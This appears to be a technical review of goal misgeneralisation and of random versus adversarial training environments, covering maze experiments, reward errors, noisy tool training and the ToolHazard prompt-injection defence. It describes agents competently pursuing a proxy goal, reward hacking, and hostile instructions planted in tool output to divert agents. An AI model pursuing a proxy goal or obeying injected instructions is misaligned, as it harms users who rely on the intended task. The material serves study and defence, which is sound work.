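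The theorem for expected return assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, that every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, and that α is at most ε. Under these assumptions, some policy within ε of the best training return pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment but falls more than βC short on the true goal. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α.

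The theorem for minimax regret assumes an adversary that can choose any mixture of levels in the level space and always finds the one with the highest regret. Because the agent can observe the level, one policy can behave optimally on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an expected return within ε of the best possible on every mixture, including the deployment mixture. This guarantee does not require the developer to know what the proxy goal is.

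In this example, distinguishing levels make up 1% of the training distribution, and the tolerance is 0.02. For simplicity, the best return is 1 on every level, and the corner-seeking mouse never finds cheese outside the corner.

| Policy | Training return | Return on distinguishing levels | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese, never fails | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner, never fails | 0.99 | 0 | 1.00 |
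| Goes to the cheese, fails 2% of the time on every level | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Both imperfect policies are within 0.02 of the best training return, so either is acceptable under the expected-return criterion. A developer who picks the higher score would prefer the corner-seeking mouse, which has the wrong goal. Minimax regret with the same tolerance rules out the corner-seeker but still allows the clumsy cheese-seeker.

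Raising α just above ε doesn't remove the problem. If 5% of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that ignores the cheese on all of them loses 0.05, which exceeds the tolerance, but one that ignores it on 40% of them loses only 0.02 and is still acceptable under expected return.

An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee for minimax regret. If it can miss the highest regret by up to 0.05, the bound on the shortfall in deployment rises from 0.02 to 0.07. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse of their theorem, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible mixture must be near-optimal under minimax regret. A developer who wants protection against every shift within the level space therefore cannot use a weaker objective.

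Hidden facts weaken the guarantee much more. The bound becomes ε plus the difference between the smallest maximum regret any policy can achieve and the smallest regret achievable in deployment. In the earlier corridor example of Beukman and colleagues, this difference is 1 if deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve optimally, so a policy could solve none of them and still satisfy the bound. To address this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest continuing training in rounds, as Beukman and colleagues do.

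### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three worlds, each a grid of 13 by 13 tiles with randomly placed walls.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Mostly non-distinguishing levels | Mostly distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
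| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, and added runs at zero and 100%. They compared domain randomisation (DR) with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They trained every method for 200 million steps in the two cheese worlds and 400 million in Keys and Chests, then tested on 256 distinguishing levels.

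To learn the true goal, DR needed about 10% of training levels to be distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, its agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and poorly on distinguishing ones. Low scores alone could mean that the agents were incompetent, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored them on the proxy goal. The proxy return rose as the true return fell, which shows that the agents were competently pursuing the wrong goal.

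In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with DR learned the wrong goal even though they saw many distinguishing levels. At 256 levels per training batch, a run of 200 million steps contains about 1.56 million levels, so when 1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents trained on roughly 15,600 of them. That was enough to learn from, but ignoring those levels reduced average return very little.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method was robust when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the levels drawn at random, and some stayed robust at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust combination, succeeding in all three worlds at every positive share tested. At 0.001%, an ACCEL run in a cheese world draws only about 16 distinguishing levels at random.

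The regret-based methods took roughly twice as long to train as DR, but giving DR more training did not close the performance gap in Cheese on a Dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran DR there for 1.5 billion steps, which takes about five hours at their reported speeds. A regret-based method completes 200 million steps in 80 minutes. The longer runs gradually corrected DR's agents at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares DR remained worse than most regret-based methods had been after 200 million steps. These longer runs used three seeds per method.

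An agent that succeeded on average could still fail at particular cheese positions. To look for such failures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed one arrangement of walls and moved the cheese through 122 positions. The mouse could generally handle more positions when training used more distinguishing levels or more advanced methods, but some agents still had blind spots. This check used only one agent per training setting, so it is better for finding blind spots than for ranking methods.

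An adversary that only lowers the agent's return fails here too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced regret with negative return in PLR and ACCEL. For most training distributions in Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was then unreachable in about 80% of the mazes in the buffer, compared with about 18% of newly drawn mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed badly even on non-distinguishing levels.

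### Why the agent learns one goal and not the other

The theorem for expected return shows that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, but not whether training will find one. Whether it does also depends on which features the agent learns most easily.

To make the dish easier to learn in Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed it to the agent in six layers of its input and the cheese in only one. With one layer each, even DR was somewhat robust when the share of distinguishing levels was small. Adding dish layers made DR much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents but had little effect on the regret-based methods. DR's 1% threshold in this world therefore depends on how the dish was displayed, and a developer should not use it as a general target.

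In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined such preferences more widely by training agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in small mazes, then offering them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour.

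Brown and Young trained many of their agents in two stages, rewarding a different target object in each. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences substantially. A wrong preference may therefore be harder to remove once the agent has learned it, which is a reason to include distinguishing levels from the beginning. The experiments support this advice only indirectly, because Brown and Young did not vary when distinguishing levels appeared.

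### How far the adversary amplifies rare levels

A mouse that has learned to seek the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere and low regret when the cheese is in the corner. The adversary therefore favours levels that penalise the wrong goal. As the mouse learns to find the cheese, regret on these levels falls and the adversary stops favouring them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the share of distinguishing levels among those the adversary selected, averaged over training. This share was higher than in the underlying distribution in every world and for both ways of calculating regret, except in Keys and Chests when regret had to be estimated. They plotted the shares but did not state multipliers. DR's thresholds give a rough idea of the multiplier required. If a mouse in Cheese in the Corner needs 10% distinguishing levels regardless of how they are chosen, an adversary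 has to multiply their share by 10 when it starts at 1%, and by 10,000 when it starts at 0.001%.

PLR can replay only levels that random sampling has already produced. It draws about two new levels for every level it trains on, so a 200-million-step run draws about 3.1 million. If 0.001% of levels are distinguishing, the run draws about 31 of them, few enough to fit in PLR's 4,096-level buffer. If random sampling never produces distinguishing levels, PLR has none to replay, however well it ranks its buffer.

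### Edits that can create the missing levels

ACCEL can exceed this limit by copying a rare level with small changes. The main version in these experiments could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese. It could therefore make many mazes with the cheese in an unusual place once it had one to copy, but it could not make the first one from an ordinary maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this version with three others. All made 12 edits to each level.

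| Edits in Cheese in the Corner | Effect on distinguishing levels |
|---|---|
| Never move the cheese | Copies stay distinguishing, but no new ones arise from ordinary levels |
| Last edit places the cheese with the training odds | New ones can arise, but most copies of a rare level revert to ordinary |
| Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of placing the cheese with the training odds | About 35% of copies keep the cheese where it was |
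| Last edit always moves the cheese to a random tile | New ones arise easily, even when the training share is zero |

ACCEL did best when edits never moved the cheese, worse when they occasionally moved it, and worst when the last edit restored the training odds. If one in a thousand training levels is distinguishing, an edit that restores those odds turns 99.9% of copied distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones, which undoes most of what selection has achieved.

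The version that placed the cheese freely filled its buffer with levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, even when the underlying distribution contained none. But a developer who can write such an edit could also place the cheese at random from the start and train with domain randomization. The case for adversarial edits is stronger in a simulator with hundreds of adjustable features, where nobody knows which one has become tied to the wrong goal.

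Edits may not have to cover every possible cheese position. In another test, the distinguishing training levels placed the cheese only within a square around the top-left corner, while the test levels placed it anywhere. Regret-based methods learned the right goal for some sizes of square, but DR scored poorly for all of them.

### When estimated regret points the wrong way

The experiments calculated regret in two ways. Exact regret was the best possible return on a level minus the current agent's average return. A path-finding program calculated the best possible return, which in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. Estimated regret replaced the best possible return with the highest return recorded on the level during training.

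The regret estimate works only if training occasionally produces a good result. A mouse heading for the corner may find cheese by accident on its way, which raises the estimated regret for that maze. An agent is much less likely to open all three chests quickly by accident when there are ten keys to distract it.

Suppose the best possible return on such a level is 2.9, the agent averages 1.0, and its best attempt earned 1.3. True regret is 1.9, but the estimate is only 0.3. On an ordinary level where the agent averages 2.2 and its best attempt earned 2.8, the estimate is 0.6. The adversary therefore selects the ordinary level, although the other level reveals the wrong goal far more clearly.

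In Keys and Chests, DR outperformed ACCEL when ACCEL used estimated regret. ACCEL also did worse than PLR, probably because its edits multiplied levels that the estimate had wrongly ranked highly. ACCEL did well in the same world when it used exact regret, so the estimate was the main problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to find the best return, as PAIRED does, or using a value network's predictions.

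Selecting levels by learnability may have a similar weakness, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test it. If a mouse never reaches cheese placed outside the corner, this method would not select those levels until the mouse succeeded by chance. Developers using this method should reserve some training for levels that change features they suspect could mislead the agent, even if the agent always fails there.

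### When the reward is wrong on the rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This assumption matters as much as the accuracy of the regret estimate, because developers usually check their reward functions in common situations.

A programmer might accidentally reward the mouse for reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. This reward is correct in ordinary mazes. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, a corner-seeking mouse earns the full reward and has zero regret, while a cheese-seeking mouse earns nothing and has a regret of 1. A regret-maximising adversary would keep selecting such mazes until the cheese-seeking mouse learned to ignore the cheese. The theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee that the mouse learned the wrong goal of reaching the corner.

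Under DR with 1% distinguishing levels, the same error would lower the cheese-seeking mouse's average reward by only 0.01, so training might not change its behaviour. Selecting levels by regret amplifies the reward function's influence on rare levels, including the influence of its errors.

*Fidelity Regret* (2026) illustrates the risk in a setting other than reinforcement learning on mazes. Language models proposed designs, and a proxy reward that took little compute then scored them. In one control, the same proposals and selections were judged against two references. Stronger optimisation raised the loss from 0.558 to 0.674 against the reference for which the proxy was known to mislead, and lowered it from 0.313 to 0.199 against the one for which the proxy was known to lead to the right design. The effect of searching harder therefore depended on whether the reward was right in the region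 the search reached.

A developer can test for this by running the current agent on the levels the adversary selects most often and asking people to judge the recordings without seeing the rewards. Disagreements between their judgments and the rewards point to errors that training is already amplifying. The test would miss the mislabelled corner if the agent already went there, because the agent's regret would be zero, so the developer also needs to check high-reward episodes on levels with altered features, such as moved cheese.

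*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the reward more systematically. It compares the behaviour of a trusted reference policy with that of a policy optimised for the current reward, and uses feedback to repair the reward. Under certain conditions, including that the true return is a linear function of known features, total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. The average regret per round therefore shrinks, but halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

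Even when the reward is correct, a low return can reflect either a missed benefit or real damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing an agent with the best possible result cannot distinguish the two. An agent that earns 0.1 where 1.0 was possible has a regret of 0.9, and so does an agent that earns −0.9 by breaking something where the best available return was 0. They propose also comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. If deploying no agent would have earned 0 in both cases, only the second agent made matters worse.

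### When training cannot include the revealing levels

Sometimes a simulator cannot produce any level that would reveal a wrongly learned goal, or running the agent on such a level would be dangerous. The developer then has to detect the wrong goal by other means.

If the policy is simple enough, the developer can read it. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent trained with its goal always in the top-right corner and lava always in the same place. Its policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, and reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task. The agent then got stuck in tests with moved goals and lava, which confirmed this. Getting stuck is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than going to the old corner would have been, because the agent may also have lost the ability to navigate.

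The agent could also ask for help after deployment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can call on a supervisor in unfamiliar situations. The agent must first recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, which is difficult if everything except the position of the cheese looks normal.

The LessWrong post *goal misgeneralization is elk hard* outlines a way to train an agent for dangerous situations without putting it in them. One model predicts what the agent would do, a classifier checks the predicted behaviour for a wrong goal, and training penalises the agent if the classifier finds one. This avoids the physical danger, but both models have to be accurate in situations where nobody has observed the agent. For example, if a mouse and the prediction model were both trained with cheese only in corners,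 the model may predict that the mouse will go to cheese placed elsewhere when it would actually go to the corner.

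## Random and adversarial environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing messages and calling tools, such as programs that look up a booking or issue a refund. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning in a simulated shop or airline, and they can change that simulation at random or adapt it to the agent's failures, just as they would a maze. Deciding whether the agent succeeded is harder than in a maze. A simple program can check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but the right refund depends on what the customer wanted and what the shop's records contain. The grader, the program or model that assigns the reward, has to stay correct when the environment changes.

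### What a level contains

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment for these agents with the same parts as the decision process used for mazes. The actions are mostly text or tool calls, and an observation may be a web page or the output of a program. A level fixes all of this for one task. For an airline agent, it includes:

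- the task, such as moving a passenger to a later flight
- the simulated user, usually a second language model with instructions about what it wants and how it talks
- the tools, and the rules for what each one returns, including errors
- the starting contents of the airline's database
- the grader

The simulated user may word its replies differently each time, so one level can produce many conversations. Estimating an agent's success rate on a level therefore takes repeated attempts, even if the tools always behave the same way.

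### Changes that keep the task solvable and the grader valid

A generated task cannot support learning unless something can evaluate its outcome, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out. The task also has to remain solvable. Most of the changes that developers make to users and tools meet both requirements only under certain conditions:

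| Change | The task stays solvable if | The grader stays valid if |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request is vague | The user answers questions truthfully | It does not penalise a necessary question |
| The user changes their mind | The final wish is clear and possible | It checks the final wish |
| The user adds irrelevant details | The necessary facts are still there | It ignores the extra details |
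| A tool returns an error | The error is temporary, or another tool can do the job | It accepts a second attempt |
| A tool returns part of its output | The agent can get the rest | It accepts the extra call |
| A tool returns false information | Another source reveals the truth | It checks the true records |

A grader that inspects the final database handles most of these changes well. A grader that compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list would reject a run in which the agent sensibly repeated a failed call, so training on noisy tools with such a grader would teach the agent not to retry. The false tool response that misled the agent may also mislead a grader that reads the conversation.

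Errors need particular care when a tool changes the database. If the simulator issues a refund but replaces the confirmation with an error message, an agent that tries again may pay the customer twice. The simulator should either cancel the refund too or let the agent check whether it went through.

Before training, a developer can test each kind of change by checking that a correct solution passes, even if it includes a retry or a clarifying question, and that an agent that does nothing fails. These tests don't establish whether the change is realistic. Li and colleagues find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct but have done much less work on measuring how diverse, complex and realistic it is.

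### How a broken grader attracts an adversary

As with the wrongly rewarded corner in the cheese maze, a faulty grader does more damage when an adversary chooses the levels. Suppose an agent really succeeds in 95% of attempts on every level. The table shows how four graders would make a level look, using learnability and two versions of regret:

| Grader | Measured success | Learnability | Regret if the best return is known to be 1 | Regret from the best recorded attempt |
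|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rejects half of all correct results | 0.475 | **0.25** | 0.525 | **0.525** |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 100 of 10,000 levels have a grader that rejects half of all correct results, random sampling devotes 1% of training to them. An adversary that measures learnability accurately and picks the top 100 levels would train the agent only on those levels. The false failures make them look the most useful, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn there.

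Selecting levels by learnability excludes those whose grader rejects everything, while an adversary that assumes a best return of 1 would rank them first. If a grader accepts everything, none of the three scores reflects the agent's real failures, so here too the developer has to inspect some successes as well as the selected levels.

A false failure can arise even when the success check works. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* trains an agent in the survival game Craftax, which also gives rewards for collecting resources and eating. An agent can collect these easy rewards and ignore the special goal of a generated level, so the level looks too hard when the agent has hardly tried it. To counter this, the paper adds a bonus for reaching the goal of at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game.

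### Random noise in users and tools

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained customer-service agents with random faults in users and tools. Their method, NoisyAgent, rewrites the simulated user's instructions before the task starts to make the user vague, inconsistent or prone to irrelevant detail. During the task, it also alters randomly selected tool responses so that the agent receives errors, incomplete output, false information or unnecessary details. The user's underlying goal stays the same, so the grader can still check for the same outcome, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent can recover from every false response.

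The agent attempts each task many times in parallel, with noise in only some of the attempts. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a group of attempts at the same task:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive result makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. NoisyAgent calculates μ and σ separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four clean attempts and one of four noisy ones:

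| Attempt | All eight attempts in one group | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1.00 | **+1.73** |
| Noisy failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

In a single group, the clean attempts score above average overall only because they are easier. With separate groups, each of the agent's attempts is compared only with its other attempts under similar conditions, and the one success under noise counts three times as much as a clean success.

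The amount of noise depends on the gap between the agent's success rates in clean and noisy attempts:

$$\Delta=P(\text{success}\mid\text{clean})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{noisy})$$

NoisyAgent starts training without noise. When the gap for one type of noise falls below 0.05, the algorithm makes that noise more severe and adds it to more attempts, with noisy attempts capped at 50% of the total. This resembles OpenAI's automatic widening of ranges. NoisyAgent does not search for the faults that would hurt the current agent most, and the study includes no adversarial method for comparison.

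A small gap can also mean that the agent fails with or without noise. Before training, the smaller of the two models in the study solved 1.75% of travel-booking tasks without noise and 0.75% with it, a gap of one percentage point. A developer using this schedule should also require a minimum success rate on attempts without noise before adding any.

### What the noise-trained agents gained

Chen, Cai and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The fairest comparison is with GSPO, the same optimiser without noise. The table shows mean success over four attempts per task for the larger model:

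| Qwen3-32B | Noisy test: GSPO | Noisy test: NoisyAgent | Clean test: GSPO | Clean test: NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 37.7% | **43.2%** | 58.6% | **60.3%** |
| Airline | 39.0% | **46.0%** | 46.5% | **49.5%** |
| Telecom | 39.3% | **43.4%** | 43.9% | **45.4%** |
| Food delivery | 23.8% | **28.8%** | 27.3% | **29.0%** |
| In-store services | 17.5% | **22.0%** | 30.5% | **32.3%** |
| Travel | 7.5% | **9.5%** | 9.0% | **9.8%** |

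Noise training improved robustness without lowering ordinary performance in any of the six domains. The average gain was 4.7 percentage points in tests with noise and 1.8 in tests without it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.8 and 1.3 points.

The individual figures are less certain. The airline scores are consistent with a test of 50 tasks with four attempts each, in which case the seven-point gain is 14 more successes in 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about five points. The consistent direction of the results across domains is better evidence, but all six domains test the same trained models, and Chen, Cai and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs.

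The remaining effect of noise differed widely between domains. The larger NoisyAgent model did almost equally well with and without noise in food delivery, but in retail, noise still cut its success rate from 60.3% to 43.2%.

The tests also resembled the training. The noisy test comes from AgentNoiseBench, which several of the same researchers built and which also divides noise into user and tool faults. The paper's main text describes the training tasks as synthetic, but its appendix lists training tasks from the two benchmarks used for testing. If the appendix is right, the scores overstate how well the agents would handle unfamiliar tasks. The comparison with GSPO is less affected, because the GSPO agents would have trained on the same tasks without noise.

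Chen, Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using the 8-billion model on food delivery:

| Version | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | **21.5%** | **22.3%** |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| No reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 13.8% |

Adding noise to every attempt was worse than adding none, even on the noisy test, and it removed most of the benefit of training. Keeping some clean attempts therefore mattered much more than adjusting the difficulty, which accounted for only 1.5 points on the noisy test. However, removing the clean attempts also removes the success rate that the schedule uses for comparison, so this version differs from the full method in more than one way. No version tests separate normalisation on its own.

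On noisy retail tasks, the smaller model made 11.4 tool calls per task with noise training, compared with 13.7 with GSPO. However, its replies were almost twice as long on these tasks and about twice as long on tasks without noise. Longer replies may inconvenience users and cost the developer more.

The noise-trained model succeeded under noise in 23 retail tasks where the original model failed. In 78% of these, the original model had gathered all the necessary information but never took the final action. In one task, a customer asked to return a keyboard and a mouse, and the original model started recommending desk lamps. The original model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have corrected these failures too.

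### Letting the agent redesign its training

Noise makes tasks harder without regard to what the agent most needs to practise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, instead had a language model adjust its own training environments based on where it had failed. They tested this method, called LLM-as-Environment-Engineer, on a grid puzzle in which the model must plan routes for several pieces so that each reaches its goal without falling into a hole or colliding with another piece.

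Training took place in three rounds, each with 4,000 two-piece puzzles:

1. A generator makes puzzles according to three settings for each of eight grid sizes: the share of training puzzles with that size, the share of cells that are holes, and the share of puzzles in which a piece has to wait.
2. The model, Qwen3-4B, trains on these puzzles by reinforcement learning.
3. A program tests the model on a fixed set of other two-piece puzzles and counts each type of failure for each grid size.
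4. The model reads this breakdown, along with earlier settings and their results, and proposes new settings for the next round.

The model can change only the generator's settings, so it cannot make a puzzle look harder or easier by changing the grader. A solution must pass eight checks, including that every piece starts in the right place and makes only legal moves.

The comparison model used the same reinforcement learning procedure but kept one set of randomly chosen settings. It therefore trained with domain randomisation. The final test used puzzles with more pieces than either model had seen in training:

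| Valid solutions | 3 pieces | 4 pieces | 5 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Fixed random settings | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Settings redesigned by the current model | **51.7%** | **33.1%** | **18.7%** |
| Settings redesigned by the original, untrained model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| Redesign by the current model, with extra training details in its prompt | 38.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |

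Redesigning the environment helped, but only if the model made good choices. When Chen, Li and colleagues gave it full details of the training algorithm and reward, it did worse than with fixed random settings. They suggest that these details distracted it from the evidence of its failures. The original model also designed environments less well, initially assigning no puzzles to the four largest grid sizes.

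The best version reduced the share of the hardest puzzles, on 10 by 10 grids, to 5% and then 3%. It put more training into grid sizes just below the limit of the model's ability, rather than simply maximising failure. Other versions tended to make larger grids harder in every respect, and some also changed settings for small grids that the model already handled well.

Several features of the study probably favour the redesigned environments. The comparison covers only one random draw of the settings, which may have been poor. Chen, Li and colleagues chose the best of six prompt designs using the same benchmarks that supplied the final scores. They do not make clear whether the comparison model trained for all three rounds, and they report no repeated training runs. The 11-point gain on three-piece puzzles is too large to be explained by sampling error across the 1,200 test puzzles, but another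 training run or another fixed distribution could produce a different gap.

### Matching difficulty to the agent

Training on puzzles near the limit of the model's ability suits algorithms that compare attempts at the same task. If all the attempts receive the same reward, every reward equals the group's mean and the algorithm learns nothing from that task. With success rate p and n independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

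$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

The chance that eight attempts produce mixed rewards, with some successes and some failures, is 99% when the success probability p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.05, and 8% when p is 0.01. Difficulty-matched simulators such as GenEnv and methods that select levels by learnability are based on this reasoning. The calculation assumes a valid grader, because random rejections of correct results also produce mixed rewards.

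Filtering tasks by pass@8, which usually means the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, can exclude tasks of intermediate difficulty. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaResearcher*, propose removing or reassigning tasks whose pass@8 is above 0.9 or below 0.05. A task reaches 0.9 when the model succeeds in only about 25% of single attempts, so the rule would treat a task that the model solves half the time as trivial. A developer who wants tasks of intermediate difficulty would do better to set the limits on the success rate of a single attempt.

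### Writing new levels as code

In *Dreaming in Code*, a language model writes the levels as programs, so they can change the rules and starting equipment as well as the map. The trained agent is an ordinary game-playing network. The method picks a parent level by learnability and asks the language model for a variation suited to the agent's current abilities. A fixed 20% of the simulation budget goes to the ordinary game.

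After two billion game steps, the agents averaged 48.6 points on 1,024 new worlds. The strongest alternative, which trained on a fresh random world in every episode, averaged 41.6 and also beat robust PLR and SFL, which selected among random worlds. Each method had eight training runs and the same number of game steps, but the step count excludes the computation the language model needs to write levels. The language model could also give the agent better equipment or weaker enemies, while the other methods could only vary the world's layout.

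Changes to the method help to separate these advantages:

| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full method | **48.6** |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Language model chooses only the goal | 42.8 |
| Language model sees neither a parent level nor the agent's results | 41.1 |

Most of the gain in average return remained when the parent was chosen at random, but there was a large difference in the hardest skills. Agents trained with scored parents defeated one late-game enemy in 14.7% of episodes, compared with 0.6% for agents trained with random parents. The language model still saw the agent's results in the random-parent version, so this comparison tests only the effect of how the parent is chosen, not the difference between purely random and adaptive training.

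Having the language model write varied levels without feedback was no better than using ordinary random worlds. Letting it choose only the goals helped little, so much of the improvement comes from its ability to change starting conditions and rules. These results come from a game with clear achievements. A language model that rewrote a customer-service task would also have to keep the task's grader correct.

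### False information and hostile instructions

The documents that search agents read may be outdated or deliberately misleading. Yu and colleagues propose a training environment that simulates these problems using a local collection of about 32 million web pages. Each episode has a simulated date, and important documents exist in several versions, so a scientific result may appear in one version and a retraction in the next. A separate language model adds plausible articles with false claims.

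Under the definition used here, this environment is domain randomisation with hostile content, although they call it adversarial. The false articles are drawn from a fixed collection and do not depend on a score of the current agent's behaviour. An adversary would have to detect, for example, that the agent trusts false articles in the style of a medical journal and then give it more of them.

The proposal has no experimental results yet, so the 20% improvement in robustness that Yu and colleagues mention is a hypothesis. One planned comparison would be useful because it tests the full environment against one without false articles and another that never changes.

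Changing the date can also change the best-supported answer, so the grader's reference answer has to change with it. If a journal retracted a finding in June, the answer best supported in May could be wrong in July. Yu and colleagues warn that unfairly deceptive articles could make an agent distrust reliable sources.

Some text goes further and contains instructions that try to divert an agent from the user's task. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, train agents to resist them with a simple reward:

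$$R=R_{\text{task}}-R_{\text{injected}}$$

The first term measures whether the agent completes the user's task, and the second measures whether it carries out the hostile instruction. Programs calculate both from the final state of the environment. If each term is either 0 or 1, an agent that does only the user's task earns 1 and one that does nothing earns 0, so an agent cannot get the full reward by refusing to act. An agent that completes the task and obeys the hostile instruction also earns 0, even though it may have done serious harm. A developer who considers that worse than inaction should give the second term more weight.

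The training combined imitation of successful runs with reinforcement learning in environments that contained hostile instructions. It roughly halved how often such instructions succeeded against Qwen3-8B in new environments, and reduced their success by more than a third on AgentDojo, an independently built benchmark. Qwen3-8B also completed more ordinary tasks in both settings. Qwen3-4B improved in both resistance and task completion, though its resistance improved much less in ToolHazard's own tests.

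The training examples came from a prepared collection that did not adapt as the agent learned. Mou and colleagues caution that their attacks follow a few predefined strategies and that synthetic environments may miss problems found in real systems. The results support including hostile content in training, but they don't show whether choosing that content to target the agent's current weaknesses would work better than drawing it at random.

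### Noise inside the model

Developers can also perturb the model itself, which is a different experiment from changing its environment. In the notation V(π, θ), an unreliable tool changes the level θ, while noise in the model's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) changes the policy π.

This second kind of robustness matters because companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* that agents trained by reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to compression. Removing 20% of the channels in one part of the network almost eliminated an agent's success on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

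Wang and colleagues' method multiplies activations by random factors close to 1 during training, with less noise where the agent is most sensitive. In the underlying theory, a channel's contribution to instability is σ²S, where σ is the size of the noise and S is the channel's sensitivity. If one channel is 100 times as sensitive as another, its noise should be a tenth the size for the two to contribute equally. They report that the method improved robustness to several kinds of noise and compression while keeping training stable.

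An agent that notices a tool is unreliable can try again or check another source, but it usually gets no signal that someone has compressed its network. Good results against one kind of noise are therefore little evidence of robustness to the other, so a developer who expects both kinds should test for each.

### Comparing random and adversarial training directly

None of these studies trains the same language model on the same tasks and budget with both random and adversarially selected environments. The closest is the grid-puzzle study, which compares redesigned settings with one fixed random distribution, but its puzzles have no simulated users or unreliable tools. NoisyAgent shows that training with random noise can beat training without noise, but not whether adversarially selected noise would have done better.

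Comparing gains from separate studies also cannot show how random and adversarial training differ. NoisyAgent gained seven points on noisy airline tasks, and the redesigned puzzles produced a gain of 11 points with three pieces, but the two studies used different models, tests and comparison methods.

A matched trial could start from NoisyAgent and use the same tasks, types of fault and share of noisy attempts for three agents:

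- The first trains with randomly drawn faults.
- The second trains with faults selected from several random candidates by their effect on the current agent.
- The third trains with randomly drawn faults and gets extra training attempts equal to the number used to score candidates for the second.

The third agent is important because scoring can take many attempts. Testing four candidate faults eight times each takes 32 attempts per task, as many as the noisy attempts in a group of 64 that has reached the noise limit. Without this agent, the trial would not show whether a developer should use those attempts for selection or for more random training.

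All three agents would need to be tested on clean tasks, familiar faults and new kinds of fault, with a grader that has passed the checks described earlier. At success rates around 40%, detecting a three-percentage-point difference 80% of the time takes about 4,200 independent attempts per method, before allowing for variation between training runs.

Running such a trial with customer-service agents would take a lot of computation. Chen, Cai and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for three to five days to train the 8-billion-parameter model once. Five runs of each of the three methods would take roughly 35,000 to 58,000 processor-hours. The grid-puzzle study used only four processors, so repeating it with several random distributions and several training runs would be a first step that needs much less computation.
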